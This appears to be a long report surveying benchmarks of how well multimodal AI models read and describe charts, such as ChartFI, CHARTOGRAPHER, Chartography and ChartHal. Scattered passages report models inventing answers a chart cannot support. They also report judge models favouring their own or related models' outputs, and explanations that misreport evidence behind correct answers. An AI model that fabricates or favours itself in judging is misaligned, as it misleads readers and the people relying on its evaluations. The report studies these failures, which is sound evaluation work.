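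Huang and colleagues also report a measure that is easier to read, the area under the ROC curve. It is the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen correct caption above a randomly chosen incorrect one. As checkers of captions written by GPT-4V and Bard, ChartVE scored 0.646 and GPT-4V 0.638, while Bard scored 0.488, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. ChartVE would score the incorrect caption higher about 35% of the time. That is too often for a reader deciding whether to trust a particular caption, but ChartVE might be good enough to compare systems over thousands of captions, provided its mistakes don't favour one system.

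Most of the checkers did best on the small chart models' captions, which contained more obvious mistakes, such as nonsense and facts from outside the chart. The general models' errors more often involved the position of a point relative to an axis, so a checker had to read the chart well to detect them. ChartVE did worst on captions by DePlot with GPT-4, perhaps because those captions used words such as "columns" and "entries" that were missing from its training data. Huang and colleagues recommended using whichever checker did best on each group of captions. This requires knowing which system wrote a caption, which is possible in a benchmark but usually not for a caption found online.

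GPT-4V was also lenient when checking the group of captions that included its own. It accepted 51% of the captions by GPT-4V and Bard, while the annotators found only 19% free of errors. For the small chart models, the figures were much closer, at 25% and 19%. Huang and colleagues suspected that GPT-4V favoured its own writing, because it also gave high scores to captions that it had corrected itself. It may also have misread bars the same way when checking captions as when writing them.

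## Descriptions of complex research charts in 2026

The charts in the 2023 audit were mostly simple line and bar charts. Research papers often contain denser figures, with several panels, many coloured lines, or a heatmap (a grid of cells coloured by value). In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published ChartFI to test how well multimodal models describe such figures. The benchmark scores faithfulness and insightfulness, the "FI" in its name, separately, so it can identify descriptions that are accurate but miss the main finding.

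### How Wang and colleagues built the benchmark

The team started with 53,660 candidate charts that a language model had extracted from papers on arXiv, a public research archive. Filtering for visual complexity, followed by human review, left 1,530. For each chart, they then found the paragraphs in the paper that referred to it. They kept a chart only if a language model judged that these paragraphs contained at least three valid insights about it.

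Two models wrote the reference descriptions. GPT-5.2 drafted a description of the chart's construction, statistics and visible patterns (L1 to L3) from the image alone. Gemini 3.0 Pro then used the main points from the paper's text to rewrite the draft, emphasising the most important findings and explaining their causes, which added L4 content.

This produced 992 descriptions. Three of the researchers compared every claim with the chart and the paper, corrected invented numbers and wrongly identified maximums, and deleted claims they couldn't verify. They kept 896 descriptions, averaging 241 words. All the manual work, including the review of the charts, took about 182 hours. That is at most 11 minutes per description, so some errors may remain in the references.

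Heatmaps make up 30% of the charts, line charts 14% and bar charts 13%. Of the 896 figures, 608 combine several charts. Wang and colleagues' counts by chart type add up to about 19,000 facts in the reference descriptions, or roughly 21 per description. About a quarter of these facts are single values, and 14% are explanations or other knowledge from the field.

### Four ways to check a description

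Wang and colleagues compared four automatic methods of finding errors in chart descriptions. Two methods checked the whole description, and two checked a list of short claims that a model had extracted from it. For each kind of text, one method had a model judge compare the text directly with the chart image. The other had a model rebuild the data table from the image and a language model write code to test the text against the table.

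The simplest combination, a model judge with the whole description, did best. Its F1 score was 0.91. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged items that were right to flag, with recall (R), the share of relevant items that the checker found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall was 0.88, which implies a precision of about 0.94. These figures probably refer to errors, in which case, for every 100 real errors, the judge would find 88 and also flag about five correct statements.

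Extracting claims did worse partly because it lost detail. In one case, "significantly increase" became "increases". The same could happen with the library chart. "Visits to South surged" gets the magnitude wrong, but if the extracted claim is only "visits to South increased", the checker will correctly accept it and miss the error.

Code has the advantage that anyone can inspect how it produced a verdict. But it relied on a table that a model had read from the image, a weakness it shared with Krichene and colleagues' critic. Some of the code also used bad logic. For example, one program tested whether points clustered in a region by checking only that at least one point was there.

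Wang and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge for the benchmark. The faithfulness score is 1 − N_error / N_total, where N_error is the number of errors the judge finds and N_total is the number of facts.

### Error rates of the models

Wang and colleagues asked every model to describe the chart or charts in a paragraph of at least 150 words. They set the minimum because the models otherwise wrote too little to cover a complex chart. The results may therefore not apply to one-sentence captions, which contain fewer claims.

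Faithfulness for the seven models ranged from 0.950 for GPT-5.4 to 0.735 for Llama-4-Scout, an open model from Meta. The table shows five of them in more detail:

| Model | Faithfulness | Coverage | Informativeness | Acuity (out of 5) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.950 | 0.336 | 0.319 | 3.23 | 0.073 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.947 | 0.315 | 0.276 | 3.49 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.864 | 0.306 | 0.285 | 3.19 | 0.062 |
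| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.859 | 0.290 | 0.275 | 2.80 | 0.057 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.813 | 0.246 | 0.267 | 1.38 | 0.054 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash are nearly tied on faithfulness, and both are well ahead of the others. InternVL3.5-14B made almost four times as many errors per fact as GPT-5.4. This difference barely shows in BLEU, because all five models score below 0.08. On ROUGE, InternVL3.5-14B even scores slightly higher than both Qwen models.

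None of these rates is directly comparable with the 52% of sentences that were wrong in the 2023 audit.

The models often confused colours and categories when a chart used colour to separate several groups. They also misread values from bar heights and line positions. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different benchmark of research figures, points to similar problems. The most common error across the eight models tested was matching a label to the wrong part of the chart. GPT-5.2's descriptions scored 91.6 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's scored 90.2.

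Wang and colleagues found that misread values led to false trends, comparisons and maximums. This matters especially in research charts, where the finding is often a small difference. Suppose a chart without printed values shows one method at 71.5% accuracy and another at 72.5%. A model that reads the first as 72.2% and the second as 71.9% is off by less than 1% both times, well within the 5% that many chart tests allow, but it will report that the wrong method is more accurate.

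Wang and colleagues tested the checkers on 16 descriptions with 938 checkable points in all, an average of about 59 each. In a description of that length, GPT-5.4 would make about three errors, InternVL3.5-14B about 11, and Llama-4-Scout about 16.

The actual error counts could be lower, because at least one version of the paper defines N_total as the number of facts in the *reference* description, about 21 on average. Under that definition, a 5% rate means GPT-5.4 makes about one error per description. If errors were independent, about a third of its descriptions would then have no errors, instead of one in twenty, and any clustering would raise that share.

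### Accurate descriptions that miss the finding

Coverage measures how much of the reference description a model's description includes. Software first turns both texts into lists of facts. Each fact has a type, such as a trend or a rank, and five other fields: its parameters (for a trend, the direction), what the chart measures, which part of the data the fact concerns, how the chart groups the data, and the item in focus. The software scores how well two facts agree on each field and adds up the results:

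Match = 0.3 × parameters + 0.3 × measure + 0.2 × context + 0.1 × grouping + 0.1 × focus

Two facts match if the total is at least 0.7, and coverage is the share of reference facts that have a match.

The coverage score doesn't depend much on accuracy. Suppose the reference for the library chart contains "Visits to North fell from 2022 to 2025" and a model writes that they rose. The two statements disagree only on direction, so by the published weights they score exactly 0.7 and count as a match, unless the software has a rule to prevent it. A model that named the wrong library could score higher, because the item in focus has a weight of only 0.1. Coverage therefore has to be read together with faithfulness.

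GPT-5.4 had the highest coverage of the five models, but it matched only about a third of the reference facts. Part of the shortfall was unavoidable, because Gemini 3.0 Pro had the paper's text when it wrote the references, while the tested models had only the image. But only 14% of the facts draw on knowledge from the field, so a model that missed all of them and nothing else would still score about 0.86.

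It is harder to say how much of the remaining gap reflects faults in the models' descriptions. The models had only 150 words, and two good writers would probably choose different facts from a six-panel chart. Wang and colleagues report no score for a second expert's description of the same charts, so there is no human standard for comparison.

They did notice, however, that on complex charts the models wrote at length about axes and legends but too little about comparisons, unusual patterns and distributions. Bai, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of existing chart summaries in *Beyond Description*.

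A chart might show accuracy rising with model size for every method, except for a sudden drop in one method at a certain size. A description that covers only the axes, the legend and the general rise could be accurate in every sentence, but it would miss the drop, which may be the reason for the chart.

Informativeness is meant to measure this. It weights each fact by its semantic level and averages the weights. The base weights are 1 for L1, 6 for L2, and 7 for L3 and L4. The software adjusts them to the mix of levels in the reference, then scales them to add up to 1, which makes the scores look lower than they are. With the benchmark's average mix, an L1 fact would have a weight of about 0.04, an L2 or L3 fact 0.34, and an L4 fact 0.29. The maximum score is therefore about 0.34, and GPT-5.4's 0.319 is close to it. Because L2, L3 and L4 facts have similar weights, the score mostly reflects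 how much of a description is about the chart's construction and can't show whether the model chose the right finding.

Acuity comes closer to answering that question. The model judge rates five qualities on a five-point scale: accurate knowledge of the field, efficient use of that knowledge, emphasis on the most important findings, explanation of causes, and synthesis across variables or panels. All five models in the table scored lowest on explanation of causes. Gemini-3-Flash scored 2.86, GPT-5.4 scored 2.53 and InternVL3.5-14B scored 0.92.

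A low score for causal explanation isn't necessarily a weakness. A chart usually can't confirm a cause, and the models had no paper to consult, so a model that reasonably declined to guess would lose marks. But Wang and colleagues also observed that when the data in a chart contradicted what is typical in the field, the models tended to give the typical account anyway. A reader who knows the field would probably find that account plausible and might not check it.

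### How reliable the 95% figure is

The evidence that the judge works comes from a small sample. If about a tenth of the 938 points were errors, the recall of 0.88 was measured on about 94 errors, and chance could move it by about seven percentage points in either direction. The uncertainty is larger if the errors clustered in a few of the 16 descriptions.

On average, the correct statements the judge wrongly flags nearly offset the real errors it misses. If it finds 88 of 100 real errors and wrongly flags five correct statements, it will report 93 errors, so a reported rate of 5% would mean a real rate of about 5.4%. But the sample included descriptions by weaker models, whose errors may be easier to spot. Most of the checkers in the 2023 audit did best on the weakest systems. If Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 60% of GPT-5.4's errors, with the same precision, a reported rate of 5% would mean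 a real rate of nearly 8%.

Some evidence suggests that this judge overlooks small visual faults. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as judges of computer-generated diagrams. Gemini scored every method higher than GPT-6 Astra did. One system got 56.5 from Gemini and 18.3 from GPT-6 Astra, mainly because GPT-6 Astra penalised small faults that Gemini missed, such as arrows that led nowhere. Judging a diagram differs from judging a description, but both depend on noticing small details.

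Other model judges have also been too lenient. In *When Figures Disagree with Text*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 4 Argon grade whether reviews of research papers had identified a known conflict between a figure and the text. Two of the researchers then checked a sample without seeing the grades. Of 19 reviews that the models had accepted and the researchers could decide on, both researchers confirmed only 10.

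A judge may also favour models from its own family, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was judging Gemini-3-Flash. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 multimodal models caption 4,500 photographs and then score their own and one another's captions. They compared each model's scores for its own captions with other models' scores for the same captions, adjusting for how generous each judge was. All 12 models favoured their own captions, and the bias was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some groups of related models also favoured one another.

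*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports favouritism in every family of language models it covers, even though no judge assessed its own output. Much of this seems to come from judges preferring text they would have been likely to write. The bias may also be weaker between less closely related models. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), judges favoured models trained on text from a model related to the judge. The bias score was 8.9% when that related model was from the judge's own series and 2.8% when it was from another series in the same family.

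If the judge favoured its own model family, it would have helped Gemini-3-Flash, so GPT-5.4's real lead in faithfulness would be larger than the narrow one measured. Such a bias matters more for acuity, where Gemini-3-Flash came first and scoring was more subjective. For coverage, both leading models may have had an advantage, because earlier models from their families wrote the references.

Computer science accounts for 714 of the source papers, followed by electrical engineering with 85 and statistics with 46. Error rates could be quite different for charts from other fields, such as survival curves from drug trials or maps of ocean temperatures. The papers were also public, so some models may have been trained on them and could have recalled a finding instead of reading it from the chart.

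Wang and colleagues' main evidence in favour of their scores is a comparison with human experts. Three experts rated 50 descriptions from the five models in the table, each working on charts from their own field. Wang and colleagues compared the experts' ratings with the automatic scores using Spearman's correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, is 1 when two rankings agree completely:

| Measure | Automatic score and experts | Experts with one another |
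|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Coverage | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Informativeness | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Acuity | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The judge agreed with the experts on faithfulness almost as well as the experts agreed with one another. This is good evidence that it can tell better descriptions from worse ones, though some of the agreement may come from separating strong models from weak ones, which is easy. But a correlation between rankings can't confirm the error rate. If the judge missed exactly half the errors in every description, the rankings would stay the same, and so would the correlation.

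The large gaps between models are therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 95%. GPT-5.4 almost certainly made fewer errors than InternVL3.5-14B on these charts, but GPT-5.4's real error rate could plausibly be 4% or 8%.

### Newer models and figures with several panels

Wang and colleagues also report that models tended to describe each panel of a figure separately and miss what the panels showed together. Yet in their acuity scores, synthesis across variables or panels was the highest-rated of the five qualities for every model in the table. Either the judge rated synthesis too generously or the weakness was confined to some of the figures.

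*CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) tests it more directly, with some newer models. The benchmark has 2,650 multiple-choice questions about figures with several panels. About 86% of the questions come from biology, medicine, materials science and chemistry, so they cover fields that ChartFI mostly lacks. A typical question might ask which treatment group had the best result at six months in one panel, and then what happened to that group at twelve months in another.

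The models had to explain their answers briefly. For 251 of the questions, GPT-6 Astra compared each explanation with reference facts that people had reviewed. It checked whether the model had picked the right object and experimental conditions, traced that object to the right place in the figure, and read the result correctly.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best of the 15 models. It chose the right answer to 190 of the 251 questions, but 16 of its explanations for those answers (8.4%) contained a factual error, and another eight did not fully support the answer. Among explanations for correct answers, the error rate was 10.6% for GPT-5.4 mini, 18.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 56.6% for Molmo2-8B, a small open model that did worst.

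These percentages can't be compared directly with ChartFI's because they count whole explanations, each answering a set question, instead of single facts. Many of the 15 models were small or inexpensive versions, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. But they show that a model can reach the right conclusion and still misreport the evidence. A reader who already knew the right answer would have no obvious reason to doubt the explanation.

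Misreading the result was the most common error for all 15 models, but in some cases a model accurately read the wrong data. One question about cell shapes required the model to find a group of mouse cells in one panel and read its result in another. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B picked the human group instead, then found the corresponding plot and read it correctly. In a free description, the same mistake would produce a sentence with a correct number and the wrong species.

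To separate the two problems, Lu and colleagues gave this model verified hints about the object and conditions for 57 questions, without revealing the result. Its correct readings of the right target rose from 29 to 42. Adding enlarged sections of the figure instead raised the number only to 30. This model therefore had more trouble working out which part of the figure to read than seeing that part clearly. Two smaller models, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, improved most when they received both kinds of help.

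## Retests with altered data and with professional charts

Multimodal models now score above 90% on some of the best-known tests of chart question answering. These scores indicate how well the models will read a new chart only if they came from reading the test charts and the new chart is no harder to read. In *CHARTOGRAPHER*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed the data in familiar charts and asked the same questions again. Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, built *Chartography* (2026), a test that uses charts from the work of doctors, engineers and traders.

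### Scores on the familiar tests

ChartQA, a test from 2022, has mostly simple charts. In June 2026, the best of the 24 models on LLM Stats' *ChartQA* leaderboard was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 90.8%. Newer models are unlikely to be worse at such charts, so developers have probably stopped reporting scores on the test.

CharXiv covers 2,323 charts from research papers. Some of its questions are about basic elements, such as axis labels, and others require reasoning across the chart. Mercor, another company that sells training data, listed a top score of 95.3% in August 2026.

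*ChartMuseum* (2025) is harder. It has 1,162 expert-written questions about charts from 184 sources, and some require comparing shapes or positions instead of reading text. People answer 93% of the questions correctly, according to the ChartMuseum leaderboard, and 98.2% of those that depend mainly on visual features. Surge AI reported in mid-2026 that several models had passed 80%. It also suspects that many of the remaining mistakes on the older tests are errors in the answer keys. Surge AI benefits if developers think they need harder material, but its figure of around 90% for CharXiv is similar to Mercor's.

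There is already some evidence that CharXiv scores don't fully carry over to new questions. Mercor also runs an extended version of the test and keeps its questions private. Four models that had scored between 92.1% and 94.6% on the public version scored either 82.7% or 82.9% on the extended one. They may have learned some of the public answers during training, or the new questions may be harder. Jiang and colleagues' method is better at separating these explanations because it keeps the question the same.

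### The same question with new data

For the library chart, the answer to "How many more visits did North have than South in 2025?" is 22,000. If the 2025 figures change to 48,000 for North and 41,000 for South, the answer to the same question becomes 7,000. A model that answers by reading the chart should get both right.

To alter the data in published charts, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 turn each image into a table of data and a program that draws the chart from the table. The model compared its drawing with the original and corrected the differences, for up to five rounds. Human reviewers decided the unclear cases. GPT-5.2 then wrote two more programs. One fills the table with new values that change rankings or trends rather than only adding small variations, and the other calculates the correct answer from the table. This gave ten altered charts for each question.

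The team kept 440 questions: 150 from ChartQA, 148 from CharXiv and 142 from ChartMuseum. They dropped 14 of the 335 charts, mostly very dense plots and unusual designs that their code couldn't reproduce. They then calculated five measures for each model:

- Original accuracy (OA) is the share of questions the model gets right on the published charts.
- Reconstruction accuracy (RA) is the share it gets right on the redrawn charts with the original data.
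- Variant accuracy (VA) is the share it gets right on the altered charts.
- Relative variant change (RVC) is 100 × (VA − OA) / OA.
- Conditional variant accuracy (CVA) is variant accuracy on only those questions that the model answered correctly for the published chart.

The table gives original and variant accuracy for the nine proprietary models and the average for six smaller open ones. The last column is conditional variant accuracy on ChartMuseum.

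| Model | ChartQA OA → VA | CharXiv OA → VA | ChartMuseum OA → VA | ChartMuseum CVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7% → 91.6% | 77.0% → 80.3% | 70.4% → 55.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 94.0% → 91.7% | 67.6% → 69.6% | 48.6% → 42.5% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% → 90.5% | 66.2% → 69.7% | 69.0% → 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.7% → 87.8% | 54.1% → 57.4% | 47.2% → 35.7% | 51.3% |
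| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.7% → 89.7% | 68.2% → 72.6% | 73.2% → 52.9% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.3% → 89.1% | 60.8% → 64.7% | 64.1% → 49.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% → 86.9% | 54.7% → 53.4% | 50.7% → 39.2% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 88.0% → 86.1% | 41.2% → 47.6% | 52.8% → 44.6% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% → 84.1% | 43.2% → 38.9% | 34.5% → 28.7% | 44.7% |
| Open models, average | 83.1% → 78.4% | 35.2% → 34.6% | 27.5% → 23.5% | 41.0% |

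On ChartQA, every model did worse on the altered charts, but usually by only a few points. On ChartMuseum, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 73.2% to 52.9%, a relative drop of about 28%. The model ranked first on the published charts but third on the altered ones, behind GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Seven of the nine proprietary models did better on the altered CharXiv charts, though none of the differences in score was statistically reliable. Cleaner images explain some of the gain, because many of the published charts are low-resolution copies, while the altered ones are rendered directly from code. When Jiang and colleagues used the redrawn charts as the baseline instead of the published ones, the average relative change on CharXiv went from a 1% gain to a 6% drop.

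A model's overall score can also rise even when it gets many altered charts wrong after answering the published versions correctly. GPT-5.4 got 84.8% of altered CharXiv charts right when it had answered the published chart correctly. To reach its overall score of 80.3%, it must have got about 65% right when it had answered the published chart incorrectly. A single right or wrong answer is therefore fairly weak evidence of whether a model can handle a given type of chart.

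### Why accuracy fell on ChartMuseum

Redrawing the charts with the same data did not lower the nine proprietary models' average score, which was 56.7% on the published ChartMuseum charts and 57.1% on the redrawn ones. Jiang and colleagues inspected the redrawn charts and judged 138 of the 142 questions about as hard as before, two easier and two harder.

Individual answers were much less stable than the average. The 15 models together gave 959 correct answers on the published charts, and 744 of these (78%) stayed correct when the charts were redrawn with the same data. The average hardly moved because the models also corrected 213 earlier mistakes. For the altered charts, the published figures imply a conditional variant accuracy of about 55%, which is the share of initially correct answers that were still correct when the data changed. This should be compared with 78%, not 100%, since roughly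 half of the apparent loss comes from chance and small differences in drawing, and the other half from the new data.

One possible reason for that other half is memorisation. The tests are public, so a model may have learned the answers in training. Redrawing a chart can't expose this, because a memorised answer stays correct until the data change. When they do, a model that relies on memory should tend to repeat the old answer, which Jiang and colleagues call a stale prediction. They call a new but wrong answer a noisy update. In the library example, 22,000 would be a stale prediction and 12,000 would be a noisy update.

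When the proprietary models had answered the published ChartMuseum chart correctly, they repeated the old answer on 9% of the altered charts (stale predictions) and gave a new but wrong answer on 33% (noisy updates). On ChartQA, stale predictions made up only 0.5%. Memorisation is therefore probably not the main cause of the errors, but it could play a part in more than 9% of cases, because a model could recall the old answer, notice that it no longer fits, and then misread the new chart.

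Some stale predictions also occur simply because a question has only two possible answers. If it asks which of two libraries had more visits, and the new data reverse the answer, a model that names the wrong library automatically repeats its old answer. In one example from the study, a chart shows the ages at which people take up and give up various activities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly picked watching television as the longest-lasting "time waster". It picked television again after the correct answer had changed, with much the same reasoning. That reasoning did include television's new starting age, three or four instead of one or two, so the model had read at least part of the new chart.

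The models may also have used shortcuts that happened to work on the published charts. One question asks in which month a line peaks. The published chart has an axis label for that month. In an altered version, the line peaks at an unlabeled month, so the reader has to work out which month it is. Of the models shown, only GPT-5.4 did so, and the others named a nearby labeled month. Choosing the nearest label was enough for the published chart, so the altered chart exposed a shortcut, although it was also harder to read.

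Other altered charts may have been harder too. People usually publish a chart because it makes a point clearly, and new values generated by a program may not make one. In the library chart, North is far ahead of South, but an altered version could put them at 52,000 and 51,000. The reviewers judged the difficulty of the charts with the original data, so their judgements can't show whether the altered versions were harder.

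Accuracy held up best when the answer was in the chart's text. One question about seats in a parliament requires only a simple calculation with printed numbers, and every model shown changed its answer correctly from 47 to 72. Accuracy was lowest on questions that depend on the chart's marks.

These explanations matter to anyone trying to improve a model, but under each of them, the score on published charts overstates how well the model reads new ones. The gap could be larger or smaller for the leading models of late 2026, which Jiang and colleagues did not test. They also left the OpenAI and Google models on default settings. GPT-5.4 scored 77.0% on their sample of CharXiv questions, but 93.4% on the full public test when Mercor ran it with extra reasoning effort. The questions differed, so effort may not explain the whole difference.

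### Charts that professionals use at work

Most ChartQA charts have printed values, but many charts in professional use do not. *Chat BCG* (Singh, Balian and Martinelli, 2024) was an early test of how much this matters, using GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash on 31 charts typical of business slide decks. With printed values, the models gave the exact number for 84% and 86% of questions. Without them, the answers were off by 55% and 53% on average.

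A few charts with very large errors raised those averages, and on the median chart both models were off by about a third. Singh and colleagues estimated that people would be off by 10 to 20%. Both models had particular trouble with stacked bars. When asked about one segment of a bar, they gave the bar's total, 50,000 instead of 35,000.

He and colleagues later measured an error of 7.2% without printed values for a 2025 Google model, on different charts, so models had probably improved a lot by then. Surge AI designed Chartography to test the kinds of reading that remained difficult. Its 100 tasks include:

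- survival curves, stepped lines that show what share of patients is still alive as time passes
- wind roses, circular charts of how often and how strongly the wind blew from each direction
- contour maps, such as those that give engineers the wind speed a building must withstand
- Sankey diagrams, which show flows of energy or materials as bands of varying width

People who use these charts in their jobs wrote the questions, and other experts reviewed them. For each question, the writer supplied an answer, the steps for reaching it, and a range of acceptable answers based on how precisely a person can read that chart. The range might be 140 to 150 miles per hour for one contour map and much narrower for a fine grid.

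One sample question asks for the height at the 50th percentile for a four-year-old girl. The reader has to find age four on the horizontal axis of a growth chart, go up to the 50th-percentile curve, and read across to the height axis. The answer is 100.5 cm, and Surge AI accepts 100 to 101 cm. Under the 5% rule common in chart tests, anything from 95.5 to 105.5 cm would pass. On a typical growth chart, that range includes the curves on either side of the 50th percentile, so a model could follow the wrong curve and still pass.

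The range of accepted answers is narrow. If the height axis runs from 75 to 200 cm over 1,000 pixels, each centimetre spans 8 pixels, and accepted answers lie within 4 pixels of the correct one. One of a Claude model's 28-pixel patches would cover 3.5 cm.

Another sample question, about riprap, requires knowledge that isn't on the chart. Riprap is loose stone that engineers lay where a pipe discharges so that the water doesn't wash away the soil. The question gives a pipe 48 inches wide and a flow of 73 cubic feet per second, and asks for the minimum width of the stone apron at its downstream end. The answer is 30 feet, with 29 to 31 accepted. Surge AI describes what is probably the same task, and reports that the flow was below the range plotted for that pipe. In that case, engineers use the lowest value on the curve. None of the models did this. Most extended the curve past its end, and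 one invented a formula.

Most of the failures Surge AI describes are visual errors. In one Sankey diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed three thinner ones beside it. Models often followed the right curve but misread its value by a gridline or two. On three-dimensional surface plots, none of them used the projected gridlines that help people judge position. Longer reasoning often didn't help, because the model kept its first misreading and calculated correctly from it.

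At publication, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 45%, and most models scored between about 10% and 40%. Anthropic published the other results below between July and November 2026, in its report on Claude Opus 5, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and on the *Claude Fable 5.2* page. "With tools" means the model could run code and crop the image.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
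| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.4% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 72.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% | – |

The best score without tools rose from 45% to 73% within a few months. The top three models' scores are too close to rank them on 100 tasks. Even for the same model, Anthropic reported slightly different scores, with Fable 5.1 at 42.6% in September and 44.8% in November. In December, Surge AI still wrote on its Chartography leaderboard that frontier models struggle with these charts, but this is less true than it was in the summer.

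The results with tools suggest that the models already had most of the knowledge the tasks required. Opus 4.8's score rose from 17% to 75% once it could enlarge and measure parts of the image, so a lack of professional knowledge can't explain most of its failures without tools.

Surge AI gives no human score for the test, so it is hard to say how far 73% is from expert performance. The people who wrote and reviewed the tasks agreed on the answers, but they could discuss them and correct mistakes. A doctor or engineer working alone would probably get some wrong. The tasks and answers are also public, so later models may have seen them in training, and nobody has yet published a version with altered data.

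An independent test suggests that the newest models still have trouble with unfamiliar scientific images, even with tools. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 tasks, and each model attempts every task three times. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best result in November 2026, with all three attempts correct on 103 tasks (64%). Using tools more often didn't reliably improve scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same (60% vs. 59%).

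### From answers to descriptions

GPT-5.4 answered 55% of the altered ChartMuseum questions correctly, but Wang and colleagues found that about 95% of the facts in its descriptions of research charts were correct. The two tests used different charts, and a model writing a description can leave out values it would misread.

The scoring also differs. A Chartography task often needs several readings and gives credit only for the final answer. Suppose each task needs four readings, one mistake makes the answer wrong, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each reading right with probability p then scores p⁴. A score of 45% would mean that about 82% of its readings were right, and a score of 73% about 92%. A description that listed the four readings separately would contain far fewer errors than the test score suggests.

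Some statements about a chart need little precision, such as "Patients on the new drug lived longer," which depends only on which survival curve is higher. To report that "median survival was 14 months," a model must find where the curve crosses 50% and read down to the time axis, the kind of step at which models failed in Chartography. A research digest is likely to quote the median because readers want a number. Test results like these are most useful as a warning about particular statements, especially exact values from charts without printed numbers.

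Questions can also reveal omissions that a count of errors in descriptions would miss. The models that overlooked three thin flows in the Sankey diagram could have written "Most of the sector's supply comes from one source." That sentence would be correct if the largest flow supplied most of the total, but it wouldn't tell a reader about the other three sources.

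## What models say when the chart does not show the answer

Some questions ask for information that a chart doesn't show. The library chart, for example, has no figures for 2021 and doesn't show why visits to North fell. A question can also contain a false premise, meaning an assumption that the chart contradicts, such as "Why did visits to North rise after 2023?" A faithful model would reply that the chart doesn't show the information or that the premise is wrong, but many models make up an answer.

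Most of the tests so far don't check what models say when a chart doesn't show the answer. In ChartFI, about 95% of the facts in GPT-5.4's descriptions were correct, but the model could choose what to describe, and the prompt contained no false claims. ChartHal, a benchmark from September 2025, asks questions that a chart can't answer. SciFigBench, which Oamen and colleagues published in August 2026, also blurs labels and puts false claims into captions.

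### Twelve kinds of question

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind ChartFI, sorted the 1,062 questions in *ChartHal* by type and by how they relate to the chart. Descriptive questions ask for something a reader can take directly from the chart. Reasoning questions require a calculation or an inference. Open-ended questions ask for an analysis or prediction and have no single right answer.

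Questions of each type can relate to the chart in four ways. A normal question fits the chart, while an irrelevant one is about an unrelated topic. An "inexistent" question fits the topic but asks for a detail that the chart lacks, and a contradictory one starts from a false premise. The table gives an example of each for the library chart, with the number of questions in ChartHal:

| Relation | Example | Descriptive | Reasoning | Open-ended | Total |
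|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | How many visits did North have in 2025? | 100 | 64 | 75 | 239 |
| Irrelevant | How much rain fell in the town in 2025? | 56 | 99 | 114 | 269 |
| Inexistent | How many visits did South have in 2021? | 151 | 105 | 88 | 344 |
| Contradictory | Visits to North rose every year. How many were there in 2025? | 76 | 54 | 80 | 210 |

The charts come from CharXiv and have one or two panels. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the questions and reference answers, and human annotators corrected or discarded the faulty ones.

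GPT-4o then graded each reply as 1 or 0. To pass on an irrelevant or inexistent question, a model must say that the chart doesn't contain the information and not make it up. On a contradictory question, it must point out the false premise and may then give the right answer. When a question about missing or contradicted information is open-ended, the model may speculate if it makes its uncertainty clear.

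Under ChartHal's published rules, a model that answers the contradictory question in the table with "55,000" fails because it doesn't correct the false premise, even though the number is right and the model has invented nothing. There is a case for this strictness, since the person asking would still believe that visits rose. But ChartHal probably counts some replies as hallucinations when the model only failed to object to the premise.

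### What the overall score measures

GPT-5, with its reasoning effort set to high, scored 34.46% on ChartHal. That score mostly reflects how it handled questions the charts can't answer, which make up 823 of the 1,062 questions (77%). On the normal questions, it scored 70.71%.

The table shows six of the models. The last column combines the three kinds of unanswerable question, weighted by how many there are of each.

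| Model | Overall | Normal | Irrelevant | Inexistent | Contradictory | All unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.2% | 50.6% | 65.1% | 69.8% | 19.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.3% | 58.6% | 36.8% | 52.6% | 49.5% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 34.5% | 70.7% | 20.8% | 29.1% | 19.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4o | 32.5% | 54.0% | 27.9% | 36.9% | 6.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.0% | 79.9% | 8.2% | 16.0% | 9.0% | 11.7% |
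| o4-mini | 22.4% | 67.4% | 11.5% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 9.4% |

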